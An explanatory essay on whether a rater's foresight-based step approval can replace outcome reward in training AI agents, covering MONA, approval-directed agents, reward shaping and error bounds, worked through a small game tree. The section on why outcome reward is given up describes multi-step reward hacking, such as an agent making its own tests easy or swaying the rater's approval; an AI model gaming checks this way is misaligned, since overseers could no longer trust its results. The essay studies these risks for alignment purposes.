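# Can a Rater's Foresight Replace Reward from Outcomes?

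## What would a rater's foresight replace?

Reinforcement learning trains an AI system by trial and error. The system acts, a number called the reward measures how well it did, and the training procedure makes the actions that preceded high rewards more likely. The method became known through board games and video games, and developers now use it on language models. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of work up to July 2026, describes two waves of this. In the first, models learned to reason through mathematics and code from a single check on the final answer. The second wave trains agents that browse the web, call software tools and debug programs over tens of rounds.

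When an agent acts over many rounds, its developers can wait until the task is over and reward the agent for how it turned out, or they can have a rater (a person, a model, or a person helped by models) predict where each action will lead and score it immediately. Immediate scoring is attractive for safety, but it replaces the actual outcome with a prediction, and what is lost depends on what the agent was getting from the outcome.

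### Learning from outcomes

An agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose an action in each situation, such as a board position, a half-finished program or a web page with a form on it. For a language model, the policy is the network itself, which turns the text so far into probabilities for what to write next. A step is one unit of action, such as a chess move, one turn of a conversation or one call to a tool, and it ends when the environment responds or a reward arrives. An episode is a complete attempt at the task, from first step to last. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) sets out the standard formulation, in which the goal of learning is to find the policy with the highest expected sum of rewards over the episode. An outcome reward is one that depends on how the episode actually turned out. Often it is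 a single number given at the end, such as one that records whether the tests passed.

Value is the total reward to expect from a situation onward if the agent follows a stated policy. It depends on the policy as well as the situation, since a sharp chess position may be a win for a grandmaster and a loss for a beginner. The advantage of an action is the total reward to expect from taking it and then following the same policy, minus the value of the situation.

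A game of at most two steps illustrates these quantities. At the first step, the agent plays either "quiet", which ends the game with a result of 5, or "sacrifice". After "sacrifice", it plays either "follow-up", for a result of 10, or "retreat", for a result of 1.

```
first step
 ├── quiet ................ 5
 └── sacrifice
      ├── follow-up ...... 10
      └── retreat ......... 1
```

Suppose an agent starts out choosing with even odds at both steps. After the sacrifice, it gets 10 half the time and 1 half the time, so the position there has a value of 5.5 under this policy. The starting position has a value halfway between 5 and 5.5, which is 5.25. The sacrifice therefore has an advantage of 0.25, and the follow-up has an advantage of 4.5. Training makes the follow-up more likely, which raises the value of the position after the sacrifice towards 10 and makes the sacrifice more attractive.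 The agent ends up making both moves and getting 10.

If a timid agent plays the follow-up with probability *p*, the sacrifice is worth 1 + 9*p* on average, which exceeds 5 only when *p* is above 4/9. Below that, the agent learns from its own experience to avoid the sacrifice. It will still get to 10 if training makes it keep trying the sacrifice often enough to find out what the follow-up does. Outcome reward therefore finds the best line given enough exploration, and a game this small doesn't need much. In a task with fifty steps and thousands of options at each, an agent may never try the right combination.

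The reward also has to reach the right steps. Suppose the agent plays the sacrifice, retreats and gets 1. Only the retreat was a mistake, but the 1 is for the whole episode, so a crude training procedure penalizes both moves. Working out which earlier steps deserve credit or blame for a later result is called the credit assignment problem. Marvin Minsky raised it in 1961, and Pignatelli and colleagues collect half a dozen later wordings, which agree on the informal idea, though the mathematics of "credit" remains unsettled. *Learning from Environmental Feedback* (2026) describes two errors that occur when every step simply receives the final reward: useless steps in successful episodes are reinforced, and useful steps in failed episodes are discouraged. Penalizing the sacrifice is an example of the second error.

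This problem gets worse as tasks get longer. Zhang cites a software-engineering setup in which agents averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) per attempt. Several widely used training methods give every token in an episode the same advantage, so one wrong tool call at turn 3 gets the same penalty as the dozens of correct actions after it.

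A rater who can see ahead avoids these problems by scoring each step when the agent takes it. Nobody has to wait for a final result or divide credit for it among the steps. What the agent learns then depends entirely on the rater's scores.

### The same tree with a rater

In this tree, a competent but cautious rater would choose quiet, and would retreat if made to play on after the sacrifice. To score the sacrifice, the rater imagines playing on from there, expects to retreat, and so gives it 1. The rater gives quiet 5. An agent that learns to take the action with the higher score therefore plays quiet and stays at 5, however long it trains.

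The sacrifice is worth 1 under the rater's own policy, so the score is wrong only as an estimate of what a better player could do with the position. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper on training agents with foresighted ratings, lists six ways of scoring, ordered roughly from safest to least safe. It puts this one first and describes it as the most restrictive for the agent. The second asks the rater to predict how useful the action will be if the agent, rather than the rater, carries on. This is less restrictive because people can often judge a plan that they could not have devised, but the sacrifice will score higher only if the rater can see the point of the follow-up.

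### Two choices that are easy to confuse

Replacing outcome reward with ratings involves two decisions, which writers on the subject often treat as one. The first is whether the rater scores an action before or after seeing what it led to. Step approval is a score for a step's expected later value, given before its consequences are visible, while a hindsight rating is given after the rater has seen real or simulated consequences. The second decision is whether later scores flow back to earlier steps, as in ordinary reinforcement learning, or each step is trained only on its own score, which is myopic optimisation.

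The tree shows that these differ. In this example, the final result of the game counts towards the score of whichever step ends it, and the agent explores enough to try everything.

| | Each step answers only for its own score | Later scores flow back |
|---|---|---|
| Rater scores before seeing consequences | Agent gets 5. The sacrifice earns 1 and quiet earns 5. | Agent gets 10. The sacrifice earns its own 1 plus the 10 from the follow-up. |
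| Rater scores after seeing consequences | Agent gets 10. Once it has learned the follow-up, the rater watches it and scores the sacrifice 10. | Agent gets 10. The result reaches the sacrifice by both routes. |

Information about the follow-up reaches the first step in three of the four cells. A developer removes the outcome only by both hiding the follow-up from the rater and stopping scores from flowing back.

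Process supervision, the practice of rewarding the steps of a solution as well as or instead of its final answer, usually doesn't fully replace reward from outcomes with a rater's foresight. Farquhar and colleagues point out that the step rewards generally go into standard reinforcement learning, which passes them back to earlier steps, so the agent learns to follow a process that both looks good and brings a high final reward. Many step rewards also depend on results because they come from rollouts, in which the developer continues the episode from a given step, perhaps many times, and scores the step by how those continuations end. *Co-Evolution of Policy and Internal Reward for Language Agents* (2026) describes several such methods for agents, some built on rollouts and some on outcome labels, and concludes that work of this kind mainly improves how an external reward is redistributed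 across the episode. That may solve the credit assignment problem well, but the reward still comes from outcomes.

The vocabulary has misled specialists too. In *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision” / MONA*, Steven Byrnes says he needed many hours and a 7,000-word comment thread to find out what a colleague meant by the phrase. His eventual definition settles both choices explicitly. The system thinks in isolation and then proposes a step. In a small fraction of cases, human auditors pause it and judge the proposal before anyone carries it out. Their judgement is then used to train the system only on what it did since the previous step ended. A system could brainstorm for five hours in a way no human could follow, then propose an email. This still counts as long as the system had no contact with the outside world during those hours and the auditors judge the email before it is sent.

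### Christiano's approval-directed agents

The idea of letting a rater supply all the foresight goes back to a 2014 essay by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, now available as Arbital's *Approval directed agents*. He imagines a human called Hugh and an agent called Arthur. For each available action, Arthur estimates the rating Hugh would give it after considering it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating. Hugh should rate one action higher than another if he expects it to lead to better results.

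These ratings have to estimate how good each action is, not just rank the actions. Christiano gives an example in which Arthur must decide whether to drive across a bridge. Arthur thinks the bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing, and he believes Hugh knows for certain whether it will. If Hugh gives 1 to the best action and 0 to every other, Arthur should drive, because driving is 99% likely to be the best action. To prevent this, Hugh has to rate a fatal crossing far lower than a needless detour.

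Christiano saw the scheme's drawback at once. An optimal agent may make decisions whose consequences Hugh would welcome but cannot anticipate, and an approval-directed agent has no reason to make them. He wrote that an agent playing chess should choose strong moves, whatever Hugh thinks of them. Arthur cannot do that here, because an action has to look good to both him and Hugh, so the weaker of the two limits how good his decisions can be. In the tree, Arthur may see the follow-up clearly and still play quiet if Hugh does not see it.

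Much then depends on how capable Hugh can become, and Christiano suggested several ways to help him. Most of the time Arthur only predicts the rating Hugh would give, so the imagined Hugh can think for far longer than a real one could. Hugh can rate the small choices inside Arthur's deliberation, such as which lines of a chess game to explore, instead of the final move. Christiano thought a system built out of billions of such choices could be much smarter than Hugh. Hugh can also use computers, assistants and earlier approval-directed agents. Christiano was "cautiously optimistic", but the first concern he listed was whether such an agent would be as useful as one that pursues goals directly, or whether that would take an extremely powerful overseer. Byrnes, writing later about the stricter scheme with audits, suspects that the loss of capability could be total.

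### The MONA objective

Christiano described how an agent should choose. Farquhar and colleagues turned a similar idea into a training objective that they could test, and called it MONA, for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for a policy that picks, in each situation *s*, the action *a* that maximises

*r*(*s*, *a*) + the expected sum of all later rewards.

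Myopic optimisation deletes everything after the plus sign. Left at that, the agent would learn to grab whatever pays immediately. MONA fills the gap from another source, and the policy picks the action that maximises

*r*ᴵ(*s*, *a*) + *r*ᴬ(*s*, *a*),

where *r*ᴵ is the immediate reward for the step and *r*ᴬ is the approval, the rater's estimate of how far the action has improved the prospects for the rest of the episode. In a blog post about the paper, *MONA: Managed Myopia with Approval Feedback*, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah distinguish "foresight-via-optimization", where training itself carries future rewards back to present actions, from "foresight-via-reward", where someone has built a forecast into the score. Developers already do some of the latter informally, they remark, partly because human knowledge makes credit assignment easier. MONA relies on it entirely.

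Approval based on foresight may depend on anything except what actually happened after the agent acted. The agent may explain why its action is a good idea, or the developer may run a prediction market or spend thousands of hours of research on a single score. This makes MONA stricter than Christiano, who listed "the benefit of hindsight" among the resources Hugh could draw on.

In the tree, quiet gives an immediate reward of 5 and leaves no future to approve of. The sacrifice gives no immediate reward and an approval of 1, so the agent plays quiet, as before. It can still learn the follow-up if it reaches the position after the sacrifice while exploring. There, the follow-up gives an immediate reward of 10 and the retreat gives 1, so the agent needs no foresight to prefer the follow-up. But learning this doesn't change the sacrifice's score, which remains 1 because the rater still imagines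 retreating. The agent therefore has no reason to play the sacrifice and reach the position where it could use the follow-up.

### Why give up outcome reward at all?

In the tree, the results are the true worth of each line, so giving up 10 for 5 looks foolish. Outside games, however, the reward is usually a measurement, such as a test suite, a sensor reading or a person's rating, and an agent that learns from the total reward can gain by influencing later measurements. Farquhar and colleagues make this precise with a causal diagram, in which an agent has an incentive to control a feature of the world if its action can affect its reward through that feature. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, this covers every later situation and reward in the episode, whereas under MONA it covers only the immediate result of the present step and the scores for that step. For example, an agent that writes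 tests and then writes the code they grade gains by making the tests easy, and their agent learned to do this under ordinary training but not under MONA. They call this multi-step reward hacking, which means getting high reward through an unwanted strategy that needs at least two steps working together. Rating every step does not prevent it if earlier steps are still rewarded for later scores, because, as *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) observes, an agent that plans over many steps can influence the approval signal itself. MONA removes the gain from using one step to rig the scoring of the next, even when the rater would never have noticed the rigging, but it does not stop an agent from making a single action look better to the rater than it is. It also gives up very good plans that the rater cannot follow, which is why Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend it for the systems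 of 2025 and had much more capable ones in mind.

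## When does rating steps give the same result as rewarding outcomes?

The cautious rater keeps the agent at 5 because the score for the sacrifice reflects what the rater would do next. If it reflected the best possible continuation instead, the same training would take the agent to 10. Farquhar and colleagues prove in their Theorem C.3 that this holds for any task. If each action's score equals the value of the situation it leads to, assuming optimal play from there on, then an agent that always takes the highest-scored action plays optimally, even though its training optimizes each step separately.

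### A rater who knows the best continuation

The proof is easiest to follow backwards from the end of the episode. At the last step, the rater has no future rewards to consider, so an action's score is its immediate reward, and the highest-scored action brings the most reward. At the step before, an action's score is its immediate reward plus the most reward the agent could get afterwards. The agent will get that much because it acts optimally at the last step, so the score equals the total reward it goes on to receive. The highest-scored action therefore brings the highest total. The same reasoning applies to each earlier step.

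In symbols, the agent in situation *s* picks the action *a* that maximises

*r*(*s*, *a*) + the expected *V*(*s*′),

where *s*′ is the next situation and *V* is its value under optimal play. A policy that does this everywhere satisfies the Bellman equation, the standard mathematical test of optimality.

In the tree, the position after the sacrifice is worth 10 under optimal play. The sacrifice scores 0 + 10 = 10 and the quiet move scores 5 + 0 = 5, so the agent sacrifices and then plays the follow-up.

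The rater's scores don't have to be this exact. Myopic optimisation only compares actions available in the same situation, so any score above 5 for the sacrifice would do as well as 10. But the rater does have to give the highest score to a best action in every situation the agent reaches. Someone who could do that could already play perfectly by taking the top-scored action each time. The theorem therefore assumes the expertise that outcome reward would otherwise have to produce. Training may still be worthwhile, because the agent may be much faster or cheaper than the rater. Farquhar and colleagues call the result only an "existence proof". A companion theorem, for raters who play imperfectly, guarantees only that the agent does no worse than the rater would.

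### Foresight as reward shaping

Farquhar and colleagues describe approval as a kind of reward shaping, which means adding rewards along the way to guide a learner. Shaping can reward the wrong behaviour. If a robot earns a point for each step towards a door and loses nothing for stepping away, it can earn more by pacing back and forth than by leaving the room.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which extra rewards are safe. The designer gives every situation a number Φ(*s*), called its potential, and pays the agent for changes in it:

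extra reward = γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*).

Here γ is the discount factor, a number from 0 to 1 by which training multiplies a reward for each step it lies in the future. With γ = 1, future rewards keep their full value, and myopic optimisation is equivalent to γ = 0. The examples below use γ = 1 unless otherwise noted. The robot now loses exactly as much for a step away from the door as it gained for the same step towards it.

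Over a whole episode, the potentials of the intermediate situations cancel, because each is added once and subtracted once. This leaves the potential at the end minus the potential at the start. If the potential at the end is zero, every possible episode loses the same amount, Φ(start), so the best episode is still the best. This holds for any potential, even one that rates situations badly. Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that any other form of added reward may produce a suboptimal policy unless the designer knows something more about the task.

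A rater's forecasts can serve as the potential. The cautious rater values the start at 5 and the position after the sacrifice at 1, and a finished game has no future value.

| Move | Reward from the game | Change in potential | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet | 5 | 0 − 5 = −5 | 0 |
| Sacrifice | 0 | 1 − 5 = −4 | −4 |
| Follow-up | 10 | 0 − 1 = −1 | +9 |
| Retreat | 1 | 0 − 1 = −1 | 0 |

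The rater's scores over the whole episode add up to +5 for the sacrifice and follow-up, 0 for the quiet move, and −4 for the sacrifice and retreat. Each total is 5 less than the true result, which is 10, 5 and 1 respectively. An agent that learns from the totals will find the winning line, even though the rater rates its first move a blunder. An agent that learns from each score separately compares 0 with −4 at the first step and plays the quiet move.

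*Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* helps explain the difference. Some reinforcement learning algorithms keep a running estimate of how good each action is, and Wiewiora proved that such a learner makes the same updates whether it receives the shaping rewards or starts with estimates based on the potential. In ordinary reinforcement learning, then, the rater's pessimism about the sacrifice acts as a first guess, which the learner corrects as it experiences the follow-up. Myopic optimisation instead uses that guess as the training target, so it stays uncorrected.

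### Why advantages have to be added up

The shaped rewards in the table are the advantages of each move over the rater's own policy. The cancellation works for any policy. Call the reference policy μ and its value *V*. The advantage of an action over μ is, on average,

*r*(*s*, *a*) + *V*(*s*′) − *V*(*s*).

Adding this up along an episode makes all the intermediate values cancel. The result is the total reward minus the value of the starting situation. If another policy π plays the episodes, then on average

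sum of advantages over μ = *J*(π) − *J*(μ),

where *J* is a policy's expected total reward. This is the performance difference lemma, which Sham Kakade and John Langford published in 2002. Since *J*(μ) is a fixed number, the policy with the highest summed advantages is also the policy with the highest reward.

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) concluded in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* that the advantage function of any policy can therefore serve as an optimal step reward in training. The reference policy can be a beginner's or a grandmaster's, but the scores must be accurate for that policy, including the +9 for a follow-up that the rater would never have played. Modest errors cause only a bounded loss in performance. Jia and colleagues have in mind advantages estimated from rollouts, which still depend on outcomes.

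Without the subtraction, each step's reward would be its Q-value, the total reward expected from taking the action and following μ afterwards. Jia and colleagues built a small example in which this fails. The agent first goes left or right, for no reward. It can then choose a reward of 1 or 0 on the left, or 2/3 or 1/2 on the right. The reference policy μ goes left and takes 0, but would take 1/2 if it were on the right.

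| Route, with the better second move | True reward | Sum of Q-values | Sum of advantages | Advantage of the first move alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 | 0 |
| Right | 2/3 | 1/2 + 2/3 = 7/6 | 1/2 + 1/6 = 2/3 | 1/2 |

Summed Q-values favour going right, which loses 1/3, because they double count. The first score already includes the reward expected at the second step, and the agent collects that reward again when it gets there. Advantages avoid this because each one subtracts what earlier scores already counted. In the chess-like tree, the cautious rater's Q-values also double count, but the sacrifice and follow-up total 11, compared with 5 for quiet, so the agent happens to choose correctly.

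If training doesn't sum the scores, double counting cannot arise. Q-values and advantages then lead to the same choices, because they differ by the same amount for every action in a given situation. But those choices depend heavily on how good the reference policy is. In the example by Jia and colleagues, an agent trained myopically on either score goes right, because the reference policy would waste the opportunity on the left. The agent can rely on training both with and without summing only if the reference policy is optimal. In the tree, the advantages over optimal play are −5 for quiet, 0 for the sacrifice, 0 for the follow-up and −9 for the retreat. The agent gets to 10 whether or not training adds them up.

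*Agentic In-Context Learning* (Wu, Wang and Yao, 2026) gives a condition for step rewards that covers both kinds of training. At every point in an episode, the actions that are best by the discounted sum of step rewards from there on must also be best by the final outcome. When the discount factor, γ, is 0, that sum is just the current step's score. The cautious rater's advantages meet the condition when γ is 1 and fail it when γ is 0. The condition nearly restates the goal, but it identifies what a developer would have to check. Wu and colleagues add that a score based only on the latest observation can miss earlier evidence that changes what an action is worth. They also trained Transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on different rewards. When they brought the step rewards closer to the preferences implied by outcomes, the models' decisions shifted accordingly.

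### What human feedback measures

The theorems let the designer choose what a score means, but a person who clicks "good" or "bad" may not be estimating the quantity the designer had in mind. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017), James MacGlashan and colleagues found that the sign of people's feedback on a decision depended on how the learner was already behaving. An advantage also depends on the learner's current behavior, so a mediocre move counts as an improvement for a beginner but a lapse for an expert. The algorithm they built on this finding, COACH, converges to a local optimum, a policy that no small change would improve. Always playing the quiet move can be a local optimum, because if the agent would rarely find the follow-up to the sacrifice, trying the sacrifice slightly more often makes its results worse.

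*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (Knox et al., 2024) examines how people choose the better of two stretches of behaviour. Developers usually fit a reward function to such choices, assuming that people add up the rewards in each stretch. If people instead judge how far each stretch falls short of optimal behaviour, the fitted function approximates each action's advantage relative to optimal behaviour. Using this function as an ordinary reward did little harm once the researchers had dealt with one particular pitfall, but taking the highest-scoring action at each step worked better. That would suit myopic optimisation well. However, people can only compare behaviour with what they believe is optimal, and the cautious rater believes quiet is optimal.

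People who train agents by hand also tend to give more praise than criticism. An agent that adds up the praise may therefore score higher by going in circles than by finishing the task, like the robot at the door. This is a practical reason to learn from each piece of feedback separately in tasks with a definite goal.

### Turning approval into reward

Any set of approval scores can also be converted into an ordinary reward with the same best policy. Let *M*(*s*, *a*) be the full score for an action, including its immediate reward, and define

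*R* = *M*(*s*, *a*) − γ max *M*(*s*′, *a*′),

where the maximum is over the actions *a*′ available in the next situation. To check this, suppose that *M* gives the best total obtainable after each action when the reward is *R*. That total should equal *R* plus γ times the best total available from the next situation, which is γ max *M*(*s*′, *a*′). The two terms with γ cancel and leave *M*(*s*, *a*), as required.

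In the tree, the cautious rater scores quiet 5, the sacrifice 1, the follow-up 10 and the retreat 1. Converting these scores changes only the sacrifice, which becomes 1 − 10 = −9. An agent that maximises the sum now gets −9 + 10 = 1 for the winning line and 5 for quiet, so it plays quiet. The subtraction cancels the follow-up's reward, which the rater failed to foresee when scoring the sacrifice.

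One can use this conversion to argue against myopic training. If every approval function has an equivalent reward, then withholding later rewards does not in itself rule out any behaviour. It also does not guarantee that the agent ignores the future, since the agent may have to think about distant consequences to predict scores that depend on them. On this view, the developer has to do the forecasting and gains little safety from it.

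When the approval scores already exist, though, the conversion is a poor reason to prefer ordinary training. The agent can learn how good each action is directly from the scores. After the conversion, it has to work this out from a stream of rewards, repeating credit assignment that the rater had already done. It also has to learn from estimates that shift as its policy improves, instead of from fixed scores. And the equivalence holds only if the agent cannot influence the scoring, but MONA is meant for cases where it can.

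Converting approval to reward is also much easier than the reverse. It takes one subtraction per step, at least when there are few enough actions to compare. Converting reward to an approval function with the same best policy requires knowing which actions are optimal, which is the problem the agent was supposed to solve.

### How much data each signal needs

Two signals can have the same best policy, yet an agent may need far more experience to find it with one than with the other. Under outcome reward, as *The Critical Horizon* (2026) defines it, the learner sees what happened at each step but not whether the step was correct. Its only evidence about a step is the difference that step makes to the outcomes.

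The effect of one better choice on the total score is easily lost in noise. Suppose a task has 50 independent steps, each of which earns one point half the time, and a better choice at one step would raise its chance to 60%. The total score has 50 times the variance of the score for that one step, so it takes about 50 times as many episodes to measure the improvement with the same precision from totals. Delay slows learning further, since an agent whose results take a year to arrive can learn from them only once a year.

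Researchers once feared that the penalty for learning from outcomes would grow exponentially with the length of the task. Jia and colleagues showed that in one important setting it doesn't. They considered a fixed collection of past episodes, each labelled only with its total reward. The learner fits a reward for each step so that the fitted rewards add up to the recorded totals, and then uses them in place of the missing step rewards. Up to a constant and a logarithmic term, the resulting error in a policy's estimated reward is at most

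√(*H*³*C* / *n*),

where *H* is the number of steps, *n* is the number of episodes and *C* measures coverage. Coverage compares the policy under evaluation with the policy that collected the data. *C* is the largest factor by which the evaluated policy takes any particular action in any particular situation more often. Outcome labels are thus no worse than step labels up to a polynomial in *H*, provided that *C* is modest.

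Surprisingly, it is enough to cover individual steps rather than whole sequences. Suppose an agent chooses at random between two actions at each of 50 steps, and its choices don't affect which situation comes next. It takes any given action half the time, so *C* is 2 for a policy that always takes the same action. But it produces any given sequence of 50 actions only once in 2⁵⁰ (about a quadrillion) episodes on average. Errors in the fitted rewards mostly can't go undetected by cancelling, with one step too high and a later one too low, because other episodes combine the same early step with different later ones, and their totals would be wrong.

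This argument works only if different episodes pass through the same situations. For a language model, the situation is often the whole text so far, so only one path leads to it. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that covering steps is then nearly the same as covering entire episodes, and the bound loses most of what made it reassuring.

Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, studied a closely related setting in which each step can earn up to one point. They found that learning from totals takes on the order of *H*⁴/ε² episodes to get within ε of the best policy, which is a factor of *H* more than learning from step rewards. No algorithm can avoid this extra factor, even when there are only two actions and the environment is fully predictable.

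They also found that if an episode of H steps counts as a success only when every step succeeds, a learner with a fixed dataset may need on the order of 2ᴴ episodes, even with good coverage. Many agent tasks resemble this. For example, a program with one fatal error fails its tests however good the rest of it is. If the data comes from an agent that gets each of 50 steps right half the time, practically every episode will be labeled a failure, and the learner will have no successes to compare with the failures. Rating each step separately would soon show which choices were right.

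An agent that gathers its own data can look for informative episodes. Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025) proved in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* that such an agent can often learn efficiently from outcomes alone. But they also constructed a two-step task in which outcome reward requires a number of samples exponential in *d*, the number of dimensions of the reward function. About *d*² samples are enough for the same task with a reward at each step.

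All these comparisons give the learner true rewards for each step. A rater who scores a step before its consequences appear can only forecast them, and must do so for every step, whereas a test suite would give one result per attempt. More episodes will average out the noise in an outcome measure that is right on average, but they won't correct the cautious rater's mistake about the sacrifice.

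## How far can an agent surpass the rater who trains it?

The approval ceiling is the best performance an agent can reach when step approval from a given rater is its only signal. It is often higher than the rater's own performance. In the tree, the cautious rater plays for 5, and an agent that learns from that rater's scores gets 5 too. But scores that describe only the rater's own play can also produce an agent that does much better, and a rater may recognise good play that they could never have come up with.

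### One step better than the rater

Theorem C.4 by Farquhar and colleagues assumes a rater who may play badly but can accurately predict how much reward their own play would collect. The rater scores each action by its immediate reward plus the total reward they would go on to collect from the resulting situation. An agent that always takes the highest-scored action collects, on average, at least as much reward as the rater would from any situation.

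The proof again works backwards from the last step, where the agent takes the action with the highest reward and so does at least as well as the rater. At the step before, the agent could choose the rater's action, so the action it picks scores at least as high. That score assumes that the rater will play the last step. The agent plays that step at least as well, so it gets at least that score. The same reasoning covers every earlier step. Textbooks call this the policy improvement theorem. A perfect imitator would only match the rater, which is why Farquhar and colleagues describe imitation as a "0-step" improvement and MONA as a "1-step" improvement.

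A single round of improvement can take an agent far beyond its rater. Suppose a task has 20 steps, any mistake ruins it, and the rater makes the right choice 90% of the time at each step. The rater finishes about 12% of attempts (0.9²⁰). If each choice is scored accurately by the rater's chance of finishing after it, the right choice always scores higher, because any mistake reduces that chance to zero. An agent that follows the scores therefore finishes every time. This would suit a rater who makes mistakes because of haste or fatigue but knows the right choice when asked to score it.

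In the tree, the same theorem guarantees no more than 5. The agent may learn the follow-up while exploring, but it still opens with quiet. To reach 10, it must depart from the rater's play twice, and each departure is scored as if the rater took over immediately afterwards. Sun, Bagnell and Boots (2018) point out in *Truncated Horizon Policy Search* that earlier methods of learning from an expert have the same limit and guarantee at best a "one-step deviation improvement".

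### A second round

The rater can now score the agent's prospects instead of their own. Since the agent knows the follow-up, the rater gives the sacrifice a 10, compared with 5 for the quiet move. A second round of training then teaches the agent to sacrifice.

This procedure, called policy iteration, repeatedly estimates what the current policy achieves from each situation and then improves the policy in all of them. If the scores are exact, the first round makes the last step optimal, the second makes the last two steps optimal, and so on, so a task with *H* steps needs at most *H* rounds. Progress can be far slower if training changes only one decision at a time. *Learning to Search Better Than Your Teacher* (2015) gives a task in which any such method needs a number of updates exponential in the number of steps just to reach a policy that no single change would improve.

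The second round succeeds only if the first one visited the position after the sacrifice. The sacrifice scored 1 in that round, which discouraged the agent from playing it, perhaps before it had found the follow-up. If it hadn't found the follow-up, even a perfect forecast of its play would give the sacrifice a low score. AggreVaTe, an algorithm introduced in *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2014), avoids this problem by deliberately departing from the learner's usual behavior. The learner performs the task until a random moment and tries some action, then the expert takes over and the algorithm records how well the expert does. A developer who uses foresight alone could explore in a similar way, without recording outcomes, by starting some episodes in positions that the agent would normally avoid.

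The rater also has to see the point of the follow-up, or they will score the sacrifice 1 again.

Scoring the agent's prospects, rather than the expert's, also matters when the agent is less skilled than the expert. Ross and Bagnell describe a driver who can reach a goal by a short, narrow road between cliffs or by a longer, safe road. The expert can safely take the short road, so ratings based on the expert's prospects favour it. An agent that steers less well will follow those ratings onto the narrow road and eventually fall off. Theorem C.4 doesn't cover this case because it assumes that the agent can take the highest-scored action in every situation.

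The agent is therefore limited by how accurately the rater can evaluate its actions, which can differ a good deal from how well the rater performs. Cheng, Kolobov and Swaminathan (2021), in *Heuristic-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate this with a row of ten squares. The best policy always moves right, although this brings a penalty before the reward, while a small reward lies close by on the left. They guided a learner with value estimates from either a short-sighted policy that goes for the nearby reward or a policy that moves at random. The random policy collects less reward from the starting square, yet its values were the better guide because they rise and fall along the row much as the optimal values do. With them, the learner found the best policy even when it gave later rewards only half their usual weight at each step, which it failed to do with the short-sighted policy's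 values.

### Judging play that one could not produce

Farquhar and colleagues expect raters to be able to approve plans beyond their own abilities because "it is easier to evaluate plans than to generate and execute them". They have good reason to expect this, since a planner with ten options at each of 50 steps has to find a good plan among 10⁵⁰, while the rater only has to judge the one proposed. The agent can also point out what makes its plan good. In the tree, the cautious rater would never look for the follow-up, but if the agent says it intends to play that move, the rater has just one move to check.

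This advantage depends on the plan having reasons short enough to check, as a mathematical proof does by design. A strong move in Go may lack such reasons, because its value can depend on how a huge number of continuations would turn out, with no single one being decisive. When the Go program AlphaGo played move 37 in its second game against the champion Lee Sedol, the move looked like a blunder to top players. They misjudged it even though they only had to evaluate it, not find it. Farquhar and colleagues concede that MONA would have produced this move only with difficulty, if at all.

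Evaluation can be harder than generation when the rater has to establish that nothing is wrong. To approve a large program, a reviewer has to rule out flaws throughout the code, including any that the author has disguised. A competent programmer may find it quicker to write a simpler program from scratch. Similarly, an accountant may find it easier to prepare a set of books than to certify that someone else's contain no fraud.

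Developers can make evaluation easier by choosing smaller steps. Farquhar and colleagues recommend that a step be the largest unit that the rater can evaluate accurately, since a very long or consequential action is hard to judge. But steps can also be too small. A rater can easily inspect a single keystroke but learns almost nothing from it about where the agent is heading, so nearly all of the keystroke's score has to come from a forecast. With smaller steps, the agent also relies on more ratings to finish the task, and each can be slightly wrong.

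### What small errors cost

Suppose every rating is within ε of the action's true value, meaning the total reward it would bring if optimal play followed. In some situation the best action is *a*, but the agent takes *b* because *b* has at least as high a rating. Then

true value of *b* ≥ rating of *b* − ε ≥ rating of *a* − ε ≥ true value of *a* − 2ε.

In the worst case, the rater overrates *b* by ε and underrates *a* by ε, so each step lowers the best result still available by at most 2ε. The agent's total shortfall from the optimum is the sum of these losses, by the performance difference lemma with optimal play as the reference policy. Over *H* steps, that is at most 2ε*H*. If a task's result lies between 0 and 1 and every rating is within 0.01 of the truth, an agent can lose up to 2 × 0.01 × 20 = 0.4 over 20 steps.

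A task can come arbitrarily close to this limit. Suppose each of the 20 steps offers a choice between earning 0.05 and earning 0.03, and the rater scores both at 0.04, so each rating is off by 0.01. If the agent picks the worse of the two tied options at every step, it ends with 0.6 instead of 1.

Singh and Yee (1994), in *An Upper Bound on the Loss from Approximate Optimal-Value Functions*, proved an equivalent bound of 2ε/(1 − γ) for tasks that go on indefinitely with discounted rewards. With γ = 0.95 and ε = 0.01, this is 0.4 again. *An Analysis of Frame-skipping in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) contains the same kind of induction for a fixed number of steps. These results guarantee that slightly wrong ratings cannot cause arbitrarily bad performance. But as Singh and Yee acknowledge, ε depends on the optimal values, which nobody knows, so a developer can't calculate the bound for a real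 task.

The 0.01 also has to cover the rater's entire forecast, up to the end of the task. A rater who judges each position by looking one step ahead and trusting their own rating of the next position adds a new error at every step. If each step adds an error of 0.01, the first rating in a 20-step task may be off by 0.2. For ratings built this way, *Replicable Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2025) restates a standard bound of 2*H*²ε on the total loss, where *H* is the number of steps and ε is the error per step. In this example the bound is 8, which guarantees nothing because the scale ends at 1.

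How much the agent loses depends on whether it can undo its mistakes. An agent that opens the wrong file while fixing a program loses one step if the rater then favours closing it. The rater scores each new action from the agent's current situation, so one bad rating doesn't commit the agent to a bad plan. Losses build up when each mistake uses up something the agent can't get back, such as money or time, or when later work depends on the mistake. Ratings accurate to within 0.01 could never favour a fatal action, because its true value is too far below that of the best action.

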